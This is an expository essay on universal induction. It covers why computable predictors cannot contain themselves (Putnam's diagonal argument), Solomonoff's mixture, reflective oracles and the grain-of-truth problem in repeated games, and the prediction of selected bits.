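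The equation has no solution because the hypothesis's forecast jumps when m reaches 1/2. If f(m) is continuous, a solution always exists. The right-hand side is at least 0 when m = 0 and at most 1 when m = 1, so it must equal m at some value from 0 to 1. There would also be a solution, m = 1/2, if the hypothesis could randomise when m is exactly 1/2.

A jump in the other direction allows two solutions. If the hypothesis predicts 1 when m is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, with the same w and r as before, m can consistently be either 0.55 or 0.45. Nothing in the data or the prior favours either value, and a computer that cut off the regress would return whichever one its innermost guess led to.

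When the hypothesis that bets against the reasoner has a weight of 0.1, the equation has no solution only if r is between about 0.44 and 0.56. This range widens as the hypothesis gains weight. If r is 0.8, the mixture's forecast is 0.72 and the hypothesis predicts 0. If the next bit is 0, the hypothesis's weight rises to about 0.36, and the equation then has no solution for any r between about 0.22 and 0.78. Once the weight exceeds 1/2, the equation has no solution for any r. The reasoner therefore can't wait for evidence in the hypothesis's favour, because that evidence would make forecasting impossible.

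### Putnam's diagonal argument

If a reasoner always finishes its calculations, its mixture can't include a hypothesis that runs the reasoner's own procedure. Someone else can still write that hypothesis as a program and use it to generate data.

The program starts with no data and computes the reasoner's probability that the first bit is 1. It prints 1 if this probability is less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise. It then adds the printed bit to the data and repeats the process for the next bit. Since the reasoner's procedure is computable, so is the sequence. The reasoner never gives the printed bit a probability above 1/2, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss on every observation.

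The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg restates it as a conflict between two requirements for a universal prediction method. The method should eventually learn every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. The argument shows that no method can meet both requirements.

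The diagonal sequence for Laplace's rule, which defeats the rule at every step, is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The rule starts by giving 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next bit is 1. The counts are now equal, so the forecast returns to 1/2 and the next bit is 0.

We could add a program that predicts this alternating sequence and divide the weight equally between it and Laplace's rule, but the new mixture has its own diagonal sequence. The new program assigns probability 1 to the first bit being 0, so the mixture gives 1 a probability of only 0.25, and the diagonal sequence begins with 1. That bit refutes the new program, so Laplace's rule alone makes the remaining forecasts, and the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

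The diagonal program predicts its own sequence perfectly, so its lead over the reasoner grows by at least one bit with every observation. The log-loss bound rules this out for any program with positive weight, so the diagonal program must be outside the mixture.

Making its procedure more complicated doesn't protect a reasoner from sequences built to defeat it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that for any predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The program that generates this sequence is longer than the predictor only by the fixed number of bits needed to run the predictor and reverse its guess. Guessing randomly doesn't help either, because the program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each bit and print the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than chance.

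As a result, a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than this is enough. His predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce an infinite sequence. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have printed enough bits, then follows one that agrees with the data. For n = 1,000, storing the number takes about 1,020 bits. A computable reasoner can therefore learn a wide variety of patterns, but not the one made by reversing its own forecasts.

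### The cost of running oneself

A computable reasoner that faces no adversary might still try to include a copy of itself among its hypotheses, because the copying equation has a solution. But the reasoner must then allow the copy enough time to run.

Suppose a reasoner considers all programs of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps. There are about 2^l programs, so each forecast takes about 2^l × t steps. A hypothesis that runs the reasoner's own procedure would have to do the same calculation within t steps.

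| l | Steps allowed to each hypothesis | Steps the reasoner takes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | about 1 billion | 1,000 times |
| 20 | 1 million | about 1 trillion | 1 million times |
| 20 | 1 trillion | about 1 million trillion | 1 million times |

At a billion steps a second, the reasoner in the middle row takes about 17 minutes to make a forecast, and each hypothesis gets a thousandth of a second. Giving the hypotheses more time doesn't reduce the shortfall, because the reasoner then has to run all of them for longer.

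Real programs are also much longer than 20 bits. If the reasoner's own code takes 1,000 bits, l must be at least 1,000, and the shortfall is at least 2^1000, or about 10^301. The code's length isn't the obstacle, because the code consists of fixed instructions and the numbers l and t, which can easily fit within the length limit.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calculates the required computation more exactly for a mixture with these limits. To score a program on a history of k observations, the reasoner must evaluate the program's forecast at each of the k points, which multiplies the computation by k unless the reasoner stores earlier results.

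In the post *World-models containing self-models*, Daniel argued that systems such as Solomonoff induction have trouble modelling themselves because they are uncomputable, and that computable systems should be able to learn about themselves along with the rest of the world. A commenter, Jessica, replied with the same count as above. A simple time-limited version of Solomonoff induction isn't in its own hypothesis class either, because it takes 2^l × t time to run and each hypothesis is limited to t.

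Daniel had in mind a system that doesn't run every hypothesis step by step. Such a system could consider a model of itself without running it in full, though Daniel granted that this would take "logical uncertainty or other magic". Jessica agreed that the missing piece is a way to predict features of a large computation with much less computing power. People can sometimes do this, as when we know that the product of a million odd numbers is odd without multiplying them.

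Putnam's argument shows that no program short enough to leave room for a few extra instructions can calculate the whole mixture in fewer than t steps, even by a method that doesn't run each hypothesis separately. Suppose such a program took slightly less than l bits and slightly fewer than t steps. Adding an instruction to reverse each forecast would produce the diagonal program, which would still be within both limits. The diagonal program would therefore have positive weight in the mixture, but its log loss would be at least one bit lower than the mixture's on every observation, which would contradict the log-loss bound. Legg makes a similar point about running time, since reversing a bit takes almost no time.

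The reasoner can run weaker versions of itself as hypotheses. In a million steps, a hypothesis could run all programs of up to 10 bits for about 1,000 steps each. One of those programs could run all programs of up to 5 bits for about 30 steps each. These figures are too small for any practical programming language, but they show how quickly the copies lose power. These copies are the increasingly weak simulations inside the Predict-O-Matic. A weak copy's forecast may be very different from the reasoner's.

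A reasoner could also learn to predict its own forecasts from a record of them, which takes little computing power. But Jessica pointed out that a model which ignores the reasoner's code can't work out the effects of that code before the reasoner has run it. A reasoner that has always forecast rain on Mondays might have an instruction in its code to stop next week, and the record wouldn't show it.

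### Does Solomonoff's mixture contain itself?

Solomonoff's mixture has no limits on program length or running time, and its class includes every computable sequence, so Putnam's argument shows instead that the mixture isn't computable. If a program could calculate the mixture's probabilities, the diagonal sequence would be computable, so a program that predicts it would have some positive weight w. By dominance, the mixture would have to give every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least w. But it gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t, which eventually falls below w. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* uses this contradiction in its proof.

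Therefore, no computable model can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and Neth notes that this is true whichever universal programming language we use to define the prior. A computable model can simulate a human thinking about Solomonoff induction, but the simulation can't produce all of the forecasts of Solomonoff induction.

The mixture nevertheless contains itself in a precise sense. Its hypotheses include every lower semicomputable assignment of probabilities, even those that sum to less than one, and not just the computable probability distributions. The mixture is such an assignment, so it is one of its own hypotheses. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) examines which classes of this sort have a member that dominates the whole class, and Solomonoff's class is one that does.

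Sterkenburg compares this enlargement of the class with a step in the theory of computable functions. Suppose we had a computable list of all programs that always give an answer when we enter a number. We could then write a new program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on the list with n as input, and adds 1 to the result. It would always give an answer, yet it would differ from every program on the list, so no such list can exist. If we allow programs that sometimes run forever, the contradiction disappears. The new program can then be on the list at some position k, because it never answers when we enter k.

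In Solomonoff's mixture, missing probability has the same role as the missing answer. Without it, the probabilities of all strings of a given length would add up to 1. A program that approximates them from below could then wait until its estimates added up to 0.999, at which point no estimate could be more than 0.001 too low. By waiting longer, the program could reach any accuracy, so the mixture would be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out. Rescaling the mixture's forecasts so that they add up to 1 therefore removes the mixture from its own class.

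Approximation from below also avoids the regress, because no calculation has to finish before another can begin. Suppose the mixture's copy of itself has a weight of 0.1, while the other hypotheses together give the one-bit string "1" a probability of 0.8. We start by estimating the mixture's probability for this string as 0. The copy contributes nothing yet, so the next estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The copy then contributes 0.1 × 0.72, which raises the estimate to 0.792. The next round gives 0.7992, and the estimates keep rising towards 0.8 without reaching it.

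This is the copying case again, so the copy doesn't change the forecasts and keeps its prior weight forever. If the hypothesis reversed the probability instead, the estimates would be 0.82, 0.738 and 0.746. These alternate above and below the solution, so they wouldn't approximate it from below.

Solomonoff mixtures based on different programming languages also contain each other. The log-loss bound applies in both directions, so neither one's total log loss can exceed the other's by more than a fixed amount. Yet Sterkenburg reports that for any two of them, despite this mutual containment, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

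### Worlds that use the forecasts

The mixture's probabilities for whole strings are lower semicomputable, but its forecasts for the next bit aren't. Sterkenburg gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. We begin a sequence with 1s and run the program until we find a number of 1s after which the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2. Such a number exists because the mixture can learn the sequence of all 1s. We then make the next bit 0 and add more 1s until the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2 again. Repeating this produces a computable sequence in which the mixture gives less than 1/2 to infinitely many of the bits that occur. Its total loss on this sequence is infinite, which contradicts the log-loss bound, because that bound makes its loss finite on any computable sequence.

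A world that uses the mixture's forecasts may or may not be among the mixture's hypotheses. In the first case, the world draws each bit at random, using the mixture's forecast as the probability. Each forecast is the mixture's probability for the string including the next bit, divided by its probability for the string so far. When we multiply the forecasts for successive bits, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the mixture's probability for the whole string. This world therefore gives every string the same probability as the mixture does, so it is the copy of itself that the mixture contains among its hypotheses.

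Suppose the world draws only the odd-numbered bits this way, and makes every even-numbered bit repeat the one before. Half the fractions are then missing from the product, so the denominators no longer cancel. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves that the mixture doesn't contain this world. The proof uses an earlier theorem that, for some sequence of repeated bits, the mixture's probability for the repeat stays below a fixed number less than 1 on infinitely many even-numbered bits. The world gives every repeat a probability of 1 and makes the same forecasts as the mixture on the odd-numbered bits. The ratio of the world's probability for the sequence to the mixture's therefore grows without limit, which couldn't happen if the world had positive weight in the mixture.

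The world has no adversary and contains an obvious regularity. It falls outside the class only because it uses the mixture's forecasts for the other bits.

This is also why a Bayesian agent that is part of the world it predicts can lack a grain of truth. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, the agent's calculations aren't lower semicomputable, even if all its hypotheses are, so a world that contains the agent isn't one of those hypotheses.

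### Would a more powerful computer help?

If we enlarge the class again to include everything that is limit computable, the hypotheses can use the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture, which are limit computable. But Sterkenburg shows that a reasoner for this larger class could not itself be limit computable. If it were, Putnam's argument would apply again, with programs that can consult a halting oracle in place of ordinary ones.

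Kusum describes the same pattern for any oracle that gives fixed answers. If every hypothesis can consult such an oracle, the mixture's forecasts cannot be computed even with the oracle. They can be computed with a stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that use the first one. But if the hypotheses can also consult the stronger oracle, their mixture's forecasts cannot be computed even with that oracle.

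Approximation doesn't restore self-membership either. Sterkenburg considers someone who approximates Solomonoff's forecasts and has to decide when to stop and use the current estimate. If a program can make that decision, the whole method is computable, and there is a computable sequence it fails to predict. If no program can, the person needs an uncomputable rule for stopping.

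## Can a reasoner be a member of its own hypothesis class?

Putnam's argument reverses the reasoner's forecast, so it needs that forecast to be definite. An ordinary oracle doesn't help the reasoner, however powerful it is, because a program that consults the same oracle can compute the reasoner's forecast and print the opposite bit. An oracle that sometimes answers at random can prevent this. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes such an oracle and proves that it can exist.

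A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult that same oracle. A Bayesian reasoner with access to one can include its own inference procedure among its hypotheses and still finish computing every forecast.

### Questions and answers

Each question is whether a program, given a history of the bits seen so far, prints 1 with a probability greater than a threshold p between 0 and 1. In the 2015 version, the programs had no input. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives them the history as input, which lets them serve as forecasters.

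For a program that always prints a bit, the oracle must follow these rules:

- If the program prints 1 with a probability above p, the answer is "yes".
- If the probability is below p, the answer is "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

Each question has a fixed probability of getting a "yes" from the oracle, which makes a new random draw every time the question is asked.

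A reasoner can use these answers to find a program's forecast without running the program. Suppose the program prints 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle answers "no" for a threshold of 1/2, "yes" for 1/4, "no" for 3/8, "no" for 5/16 and "yes" for 9/32, so the probability lies between 0.281 and 0.313. Each question halves the range, and ten questions narrow it to less than a thousandth. The oracle can answer randomly only when the threshold equals the probability exactly, and the search then still converges to that value, from above or below.

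A reasoner that ran its own procedure would start a copy, which would start another copy, and so on. A reasoner with the oracle avoids this regress because it needs only the text of the procedure, which it can include in its questions to the oracle.

The hardest test is a program that queries the oracle about its own output. The query is whether the program will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and the program prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". An oracle that always returned "yes" would be wrong, because the program would never print 1. An oracle that always returned "no" would also be wrong, because the program would always print 1. Returning "yes" 70% of the time fails too, because the program would then print 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle must always return "no" when the probability is below 1/2. The only consistent oracle returns "yes" exactly half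 the time. The program then prints 1 with probability 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may randomise.

### Betting against the reasoner

The same solution works for the hypothesis that always predicts the bit the reasoner considers less likely. This hypothesis left the reasoner with no consistent forecast when the other hypotheses gave probabilities close to 1/2. It now becomes a program that queries the oracle on whether the reasoner's mixture prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

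Let w be the hypothesis's weight, r the combined forecast of the other hypotheses, and q the probability that the hypothesis prints 1. If the mixture's forecast is exactly 1/2, then wq + (1 − w)r = 1/2, and therefore

q = (1/2 − (1 − w)r) / w

| w | r | Oracle says "yes" | Hypothesis's forecast of 1 | Mixture's forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | never | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
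| 0.1 | 0.52 | 68% of the time | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | always | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 70% of the time | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When r is 0.52, the other hypotheses slightly favor 1, and the hostile hypothesis favors 0 by just enough to bring the mixture back to 1/2. When r is 0.4 or 0.6, the hostile hypothesis has too little weight to move the mixture across 1/2, so the oracle gives a definite answer and the forecasts are the same as before. The formula gives a q between 0 and 1 exactly when no definite answer is consistent.

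The hostile hypothesis now has a proper forecast, so Bayes' theorem can update its weight. In the row with r = 0.52, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.136 if the next bit is 0 and falls to 0.064 if it is 1. Evidence for this hypothesis eventually made forecasting impossible without the oracle, but now a weight above 1/2 only means that the mixture's forecast is always 1/2. At that forecast, there is no less likely bit for the program to print. If the hypothesis had all the weight, q would also be 1/2, so it would predict a fair coin.

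### Why the answers can all fit together

Any program can make queries about any other, so infinitely many answers must all be consistent with each other, and solving one equation isn't enough.

The proof by Fallenstein and her co-authors starts from an infinite table that gives a probability that the oracle answers "yes" to each question and a probability that each program prints 1. We can then revise the table by looking one step ahead. If a program's next step is a coin toss, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two programs it could turn into. If the next step is a question to the oracle, the new entry is also an average, weighted by the table's probability of a "yes". If the program has finished, the entry is 1 or 0, depending on what it printed. The entry for a question becomes 1 if the entry for the program it asks about is above the question's threshold, and 0 if it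 is below. If the two are equal, any probability is allowed.

A table that can stay the same under this revision describes a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such a table exists using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to revisions that allow several results, provided that any average of two allowed results is also allowed and that the allowed results don't change abruptly. This revision meets these conditions because it allows randomising at equality. In the betting-against case with w = 0.1 and r = 0.5, randomising allows every value between 0.45 and 0.55, including 0.5, instead of a jump from one to the other.

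A more elementary proof works for a finite list of questions, provided that the programs on the list ask only questions from the list, and only a limited number of them. The proof turns the questions into a game in which each question has a player who chooses "yes" or "no". The player's utility for "yes" is the probability that the program prints 1, given everyone's choices, and the utility for "no" is the threshold p. The player therefore prefers "yes" when the probability is above p, prefers "no" when it is below, and is indifferent when the two are equal. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice, the players' choices are the answers of a reflective oracle. The full proof adds extra players so that a program can ask the same question several times and get independent answers. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore calculate this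 finite part of an oracle.

### Programs that never print anything

Some programs run forever without printing a bit. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for thresholds below 0.5 and "no" for thresholds above 0.7. For thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7, the rules do not determine the answer.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires the oracle to answer "yes" for every threshold below a single crossover value and "no" for every threshold above it. If the crossover is 0.6, the reasoner treats the program as forecasting 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle has completed the program's forecast by dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outcomes. The crossover can be any value from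 0.5 to 0.7, and need not be the 0.625 that rescaling would give. Under the looser definition of Leike and colleagues, the oracle may randomise its answer at any threshold in that range, so repeated searches can end at different values, and the completed forecast is their average.

Because of this freedom, a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. Its answers about a program that runs forever may be the same as its answers about a program that prints 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to decide halting. Their proof uses an oracle whose answers a computer can approximate in the limit, although it can't determine how close the approximation is at any point. If a program could decide halting with this oracle, it could also determine when the approximation was close enough. It could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself, without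 querying the oracle for that answer, and print the opposite. The program would use no random answers, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that a similar argument shows reflective oracles aren't computable.

### Searching for an oracle

The oracle in that proof comes from a search. We number all the questions. At stage k, the search has a table of answers to the first k questions, with each probability of a "yes" rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. To test the table, we run the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table to answer their oracle calls. If a program needs an answer that isn't in the table, or runs out of time, we count it as printing nothing. We also count a small probability as printing nothing, to cover the rounding error.

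The test can therefore only underestimate how often a program prints each bit. If a program already prints 1 with a probability above its threshold, running it longer won't change that, and a table whose entry for that question isn't "yes" must be wrong. When a table passes, the search extends it by one question and rounds more finely. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table.

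Each stage has a finite number of possible tables, so the search can return to it only a finite number of times. Every answer eventually settles, and the settled answers form a reflective oracle. But we can never be sure that the current answer to a question is final, because a contradiction may appear only after a very long run. The number of possible tables also grows quickly, reaching about 10^30 for ten questions with the programs limited to ten steps.

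Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to programs that print more than two symbols and keep the stricter rule of a single crossover value.

### The mixture as one of its own hypotheses

Given a reflective oracle, we can now build a mixture whose hypotheses are all the programs that can consult it, with the oracle completing their forecasts. Is the mixture itself one of these programs?

Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and no data have arrived yet. To find the mixture's forecast to within 0.001, a program can ignore every hypothesis after the 11th, because their total weight is less than 0.0005. It asks 11 questions about each of the remaining hypotheses, which gives each one's forecast with an error of less than 0.0005. This takes 121 questions in total, and the program doesn't run any of the hypotheses. To print 1 with the right probability, it generates a random number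 between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and refines its estimate of the forecast until it can tell which of the two is larger. It prints 1 if the random number is smaller.

Once there are data, the program also needs the posterior weights, and calculating them with Bayes' theorem requires dividing by the mixture's own probability for the history so far. This is not circular, because that probability is the product of the mixture's forecasts for each bit in the history, and each forecast depends only on the bits before it. The calculation goes back one bit at a time and stops at the first bit.

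Solomonoff's weights cause a further difficulty. They add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below, so it can't find the forecast to a chosen accuracy in the way just described. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that contains its own description. For a history x and a possible next bit b, it prints b with probability

Σ w(h) × h(xb) / ξ(x)

where xb is the history followed by b, and ξ(x) is the probability that the program's own completed forecasts gave to the history. The program finds ξ(x) by asking the oracle about itself. The probabilities for the two bits may add up to less than 1, and the oracle then shares out the rest. The completed forecast for b is therefore at least as large as the sum above. Multiplying by ξ(x) gives

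ξ(xb) ≥ Σ w(h) × h(xb) ≥ w(h) × h(xb)

which is dominance. The log-loss bound therefore holds for every program that can consult the oracle. If the weights add up to 1, this program is exactly the Bayesian mixture. If they don't, it is a slightly more generous version of the mixture, but it dominates every hypothesis all the same.

Leike and colleagues headed their version of this result "Bayes is in the Class", meaning that an own-procedure hypothesis can have positive weight and make exactly the reasoner's forecasts. A short program can serve as this hypothesis, since it only has to query the oracle about what the mixture program would print. Solomonoff's original mixture was a member of its own class only as an assignment of probabilities to whole strings, and its hypotheses couldn't use its forecasts for the next bit, as they can with the oracle. The world that follows the reasoner's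 forecasts on odd-numbered bits and repeats each of those bits on the next turn was outside Solomonoff's class but is in this one.

Even as a member of the class, a hypothesis that copies the reasoner's forecasts changes neither those forecasts nor its own weight. The benefit comes from hypotheses that use the reasoner's forecasts as one part of a larger model. Kusum's theorems address how well the mixture predicts when it includes such hypotheses.

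### Reasoners of equal power

The grain-of-truth problem first arose in game theory. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and learn about each other by Bayesian updating. They proved that if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others use, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The hard part is finding a set of strategies that contains the best strategy for a player who is uncertain which of them the others are using.

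Some small hypothesis classes do contain the reasoner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. In a single round, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Consider the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect forever after that. A player who thinks the opponent is using one of these does best with a strategy from the same set, whatever the prior. Leike and colleagues point out that if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, the best strategy for an uncertain player is no longer in the set. They consider this typical, because a Bayesian usually has to be more powerful than the things it reasons about.

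A Bayesian reasoner normally has to be more powerful than anything it models, so two reasoners cannot model each other. The reflective oracle removes this requirement. A reasoner that uses the oracle is a program that consults it, and so is a world that contains other such reasoners, as long as the rest of that world is computable. Each reasoner's hypotheses include all programs that consult the oracle, so it gives every one of these worlds positive weight.

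Two reasoners, Anna and Ben, each have a lamp. Every evening they turn their lamps on or off at the same moment, and both can see both lamps. Anna turns hers on with the probability she assigns to Ben's being on. Ben turns his on with the probability he assigns to Anna's being off. Neither knows the other's rule, and each has the whole class of oracle programs as hypotheses.

The process that controls the lamps is an oracle program, because it only looks up two mixtures' forecasts and tosses coins. Both reasoners give it positive weight, so their forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Anna's lamp is on with probability a, where a is her forecast that Ben's lamp will be on. Ben's lamp is on with probability 1 − b, where b is his forecast that Anna's lamp will be on. Accurate forecasts require a = 1 − b and b = a, so both must approach 1/2. Two ordinary Solomonoff reasoners would have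 no such guarantee, because their forecasts are too hard to compute for either reasoner to be among the other's hypotheses.

The lamps behave much like the players in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player tried to choose by running the other's program, neither would ever finish. With a reflective oracle, each player shows heads with probability 1/2, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

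Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper solved the problem for its main case, where the players must also learn what game they are playing, but didn't correctly state and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the players know the game. They supply that proof, showing that Bayesian players whose priors cover every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out will come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. They find it surprising that such players end up with randomised equilibria, since a Bayesian always has a best strategy that involves no randomness. How these players choose their actions is a planning question that raises its own problems.

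### An oracle for the reasoner's own forecasts

Meulemans and colleagues look for a class of hypotheses that meets three requirements. It should include every computable world. It should also include every world that combines a computable environment with Bayesian agents that use the class. Finally, it should contain no more uncomputable worlds than the first two requirements demand. They show that reflective oracles provide one solution, and they propose another, the reflective universal inductor.

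As before, the inductor is a mixture over programs that can consult an oracle, but this oracle answers questions only about the inductor's own forecasts. Each question is whether, given a particular history, the inductor assigns a possible next bit a probability greater than a threshold p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case it may randomise. A hypothesis that bets against the inductor can query the oracle directly with a threshold of 1/2, and the solution is the same as before.

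The definition is circular, because the oracle describes a mixture of programs whose behaviour depends on the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, including Solomonoff's. Their proof requires each program to set a maximum number of oracle queries before printing each bit, without using the oracle to set it. A program can still find the inductor's forecast to any accuracy fixed in advance.

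| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | any program that can consult the oracle | the inductor's forecasts |
| Missing probability of a program that never prints | the oracle shares it between 0 and 1 | it stays missing |
| Priors | reasoners can have different ones | everyone shares one |
| Number of questions for each bit | unlimited | limited in advance |

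The second row affects the forecasts. Suppose a program that runs forever without output has a weight of 0.1, and the other hypotheses together give a probability of 0.8 that the next bit is 1. The inductor gets no forecast from the program, so it gives 1 a probability of 0.72 and 0 a probability of 0.18, and leaves 0.1 unassigned. The program's weight drops to zero as soon as any bit appears. A reflective oracle could complete the program's forecast by giving the next bit any probability of being 1, so the mixture's probability could be anything from 0.72 to 0.82. If the oracle set that probability to 1 and the next bit was a 1, the program's weight would rise to 0.122, even though the program itself had predicted nothing.

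Meulemans and colleagues think this departs from the spirit of Solomonoff induction, because the oracle's arbitrary choices have nothing to do with how simple a program is. They acknowledge that this matters little if the real world is computable, since the log-loss bound and the convergence theorem still hold. The inductor has a different drawback: its limit on questions means that an agent using it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues hope that later work will combine the advantages of the oracle and the inductor.

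### Which oracle?

The rules don't determine a unique reflective oracle. The hypothesis that favors the same outcome as the mixture's forecast, instead of the opposite one, already had two consistent solutions, 0.55 and 0.45. The rules allow an oracle to answer "yes", which produces the first, or "no", which produces the second. They also allow it to answer "yes" half the time, which produces a third solution, 0.5.

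Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. Suppose two people walk towards each other on a narrow path, and each wants to step to their own left if the other steps left, and to their own right if the other steps right. Under one oracle they both step left, under another they both step right, and under a third they each toss a coin and sometimes collide. The choice of oracle, rather than the players' reasoning about each other, determines which equilibrium they follow.

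The reasoners must also share the oracle. If Anna and Ben had different oracles, Ben's behaviour might not match any program that uses Anna's, and Anna could lose her grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues therefore qualify their result, saying that equilibria arise naturally only to the extent that it is natural to give every player the same oracle. The inductor may have the same problem, since Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether a given prior determines a unique inductor.

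### Seeing a stronger reasoner's answer

A reflective oracle makes possible a model that runs the reasoner's own procedure, but only a machine with the oracle can compute that model. An ordinary computer can search for an oracle and use its provisional answers, without knowing which are final. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, see reflective oracles as a real advantage for agents. The agent AIXI is harder to compute than its own hypotheses, whereas a version with a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than its hypotheses and has an algorithm that keeps improving its answers as it runs. But this version still assumes unlimited computation, which they call a "(serious) limitation" because it leaves unclear how such an agent would handle improving itself.

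Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the 2015 and 2016 papers, raised a related objection in the discussion of *World-models containing self-models*. When an agent with a reflective oracle predicts a smarter agent, she wrote, "it is already able to see that smarter agent's distribution over actions". With ten oracle queries, a program can find the smarter agent's forecast to within a thousandth, even if that agent would need 2^1000 steps to compute it. Without the oracle, a hypothesis with a time limit has to predict the result of a calculation that takes far longer than the limit allows. The oracle supplies that result, so it doesn't explain how a weak reasoner could estimate it.

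Taylor thought that a solution for limited reasoners might resemble a reflective oracle more closely as their computing power grew. It would still need to explain why a weak agent can reason about a strong one at all. People who replied suggested that "optimal predictors", a separate proposal for reasoners with limited computing power, might replace the oracle, but noted that both are tools for analysis, not algorithms anyone could run.

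## What can a predictor learn from hypotheses built on its own forecasts?

In the sequence 00 11 11 00 11 00…, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. A person soon learns to predict the even-numbered bits. The usual theorems don't guarantee that Solomonoff's mixture will too, because they assume that a program generates the whole sequence. Here the odd-numbered bits may come from a source that no program can imitate.

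*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists this question among the theory's unsolved problems. The question matters for tasks such as reading handwriting, where the data alternate between images of characters and their labels. A fairly simple program may find the label from the image even if no simple program generates the images. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives this example and proves that the mixture can fail to learn even the repeated bits.

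### How the ordinary mixture fails

The failure comes from programs that print the data so far and then nothing more. Their weight is the probability missing from the mixture's forecasts, and an adversary can make that weight large by choosing the odd-numbered bits.

Lattimore and colleagues start by using the mixture's own probabilities to build a finite string. They pick a small threshold, such as 2^−20, and approximate the mixture's probabilities from below. Whenever the estimate for the string plus one more bit rises above the threshold, they extend the string with the other bit. Each extension excludes a continuation with probability above 2^−20, so there can be at most about a million extensions. When the extensions stop, neither one-bit continuation of the string has a probability above 2^−20.

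The finished string has a much higher probability than its continuations, because a short program can carry out the same procedure. The only number the program needs is 20. If the program has a weight of 2^−10, the string has a probability of at least 2^−10, while its two continuations together have at most 2^−19. The mixture then assigns a probability of at least 99.8% to the sequence having ended. A real program would take more than 10 bits, but a lower threshold makes up for this, since moving from 2^−20 to 2^−1000 adds only about a dozen bits to the program.

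Joining such strings, with lower and lower thresholds, produces an infinite sequence on which the mixture repeatedly assigns probability close to 1 to the data having ended. Writing every bit twice makes the sequence follow the repetition rule. At infinitely many even-numbered positions, the missing probability exceeds a fixed positive amount, so the forecast for the correct bit doesn't approach 1.

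Rescaling the forecasts for 0 and 1 to add up to 1 solves this problem. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled forecast for the correct bit approaches 1 on every sequence that follows the rule. The same holds for any program that, after every history, either predicts the next bit or declines to, and is never wrong about the sequence. The result surprised them because the other prediction theorems they knew of hold with or without rescaling.

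Lattimore and colleagues' proof compares the probability that a random program's output starts with a given string with the probability that a random program prints exactly that string and stops. If a program's output breaks the rule, cutting it off at the first violation gives a program that prints a finite string and stops. The probability that an output starts with a history followed by the wrong bit is therefore at most about the probability that a program prints exactly that history and stops. Along every infinite sequence, this second probability becomes negligible compared with the probability that an output starts with the history. Lattimore and colleagues took that last fact from a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, couldn't find a public version, but their own results imply it.

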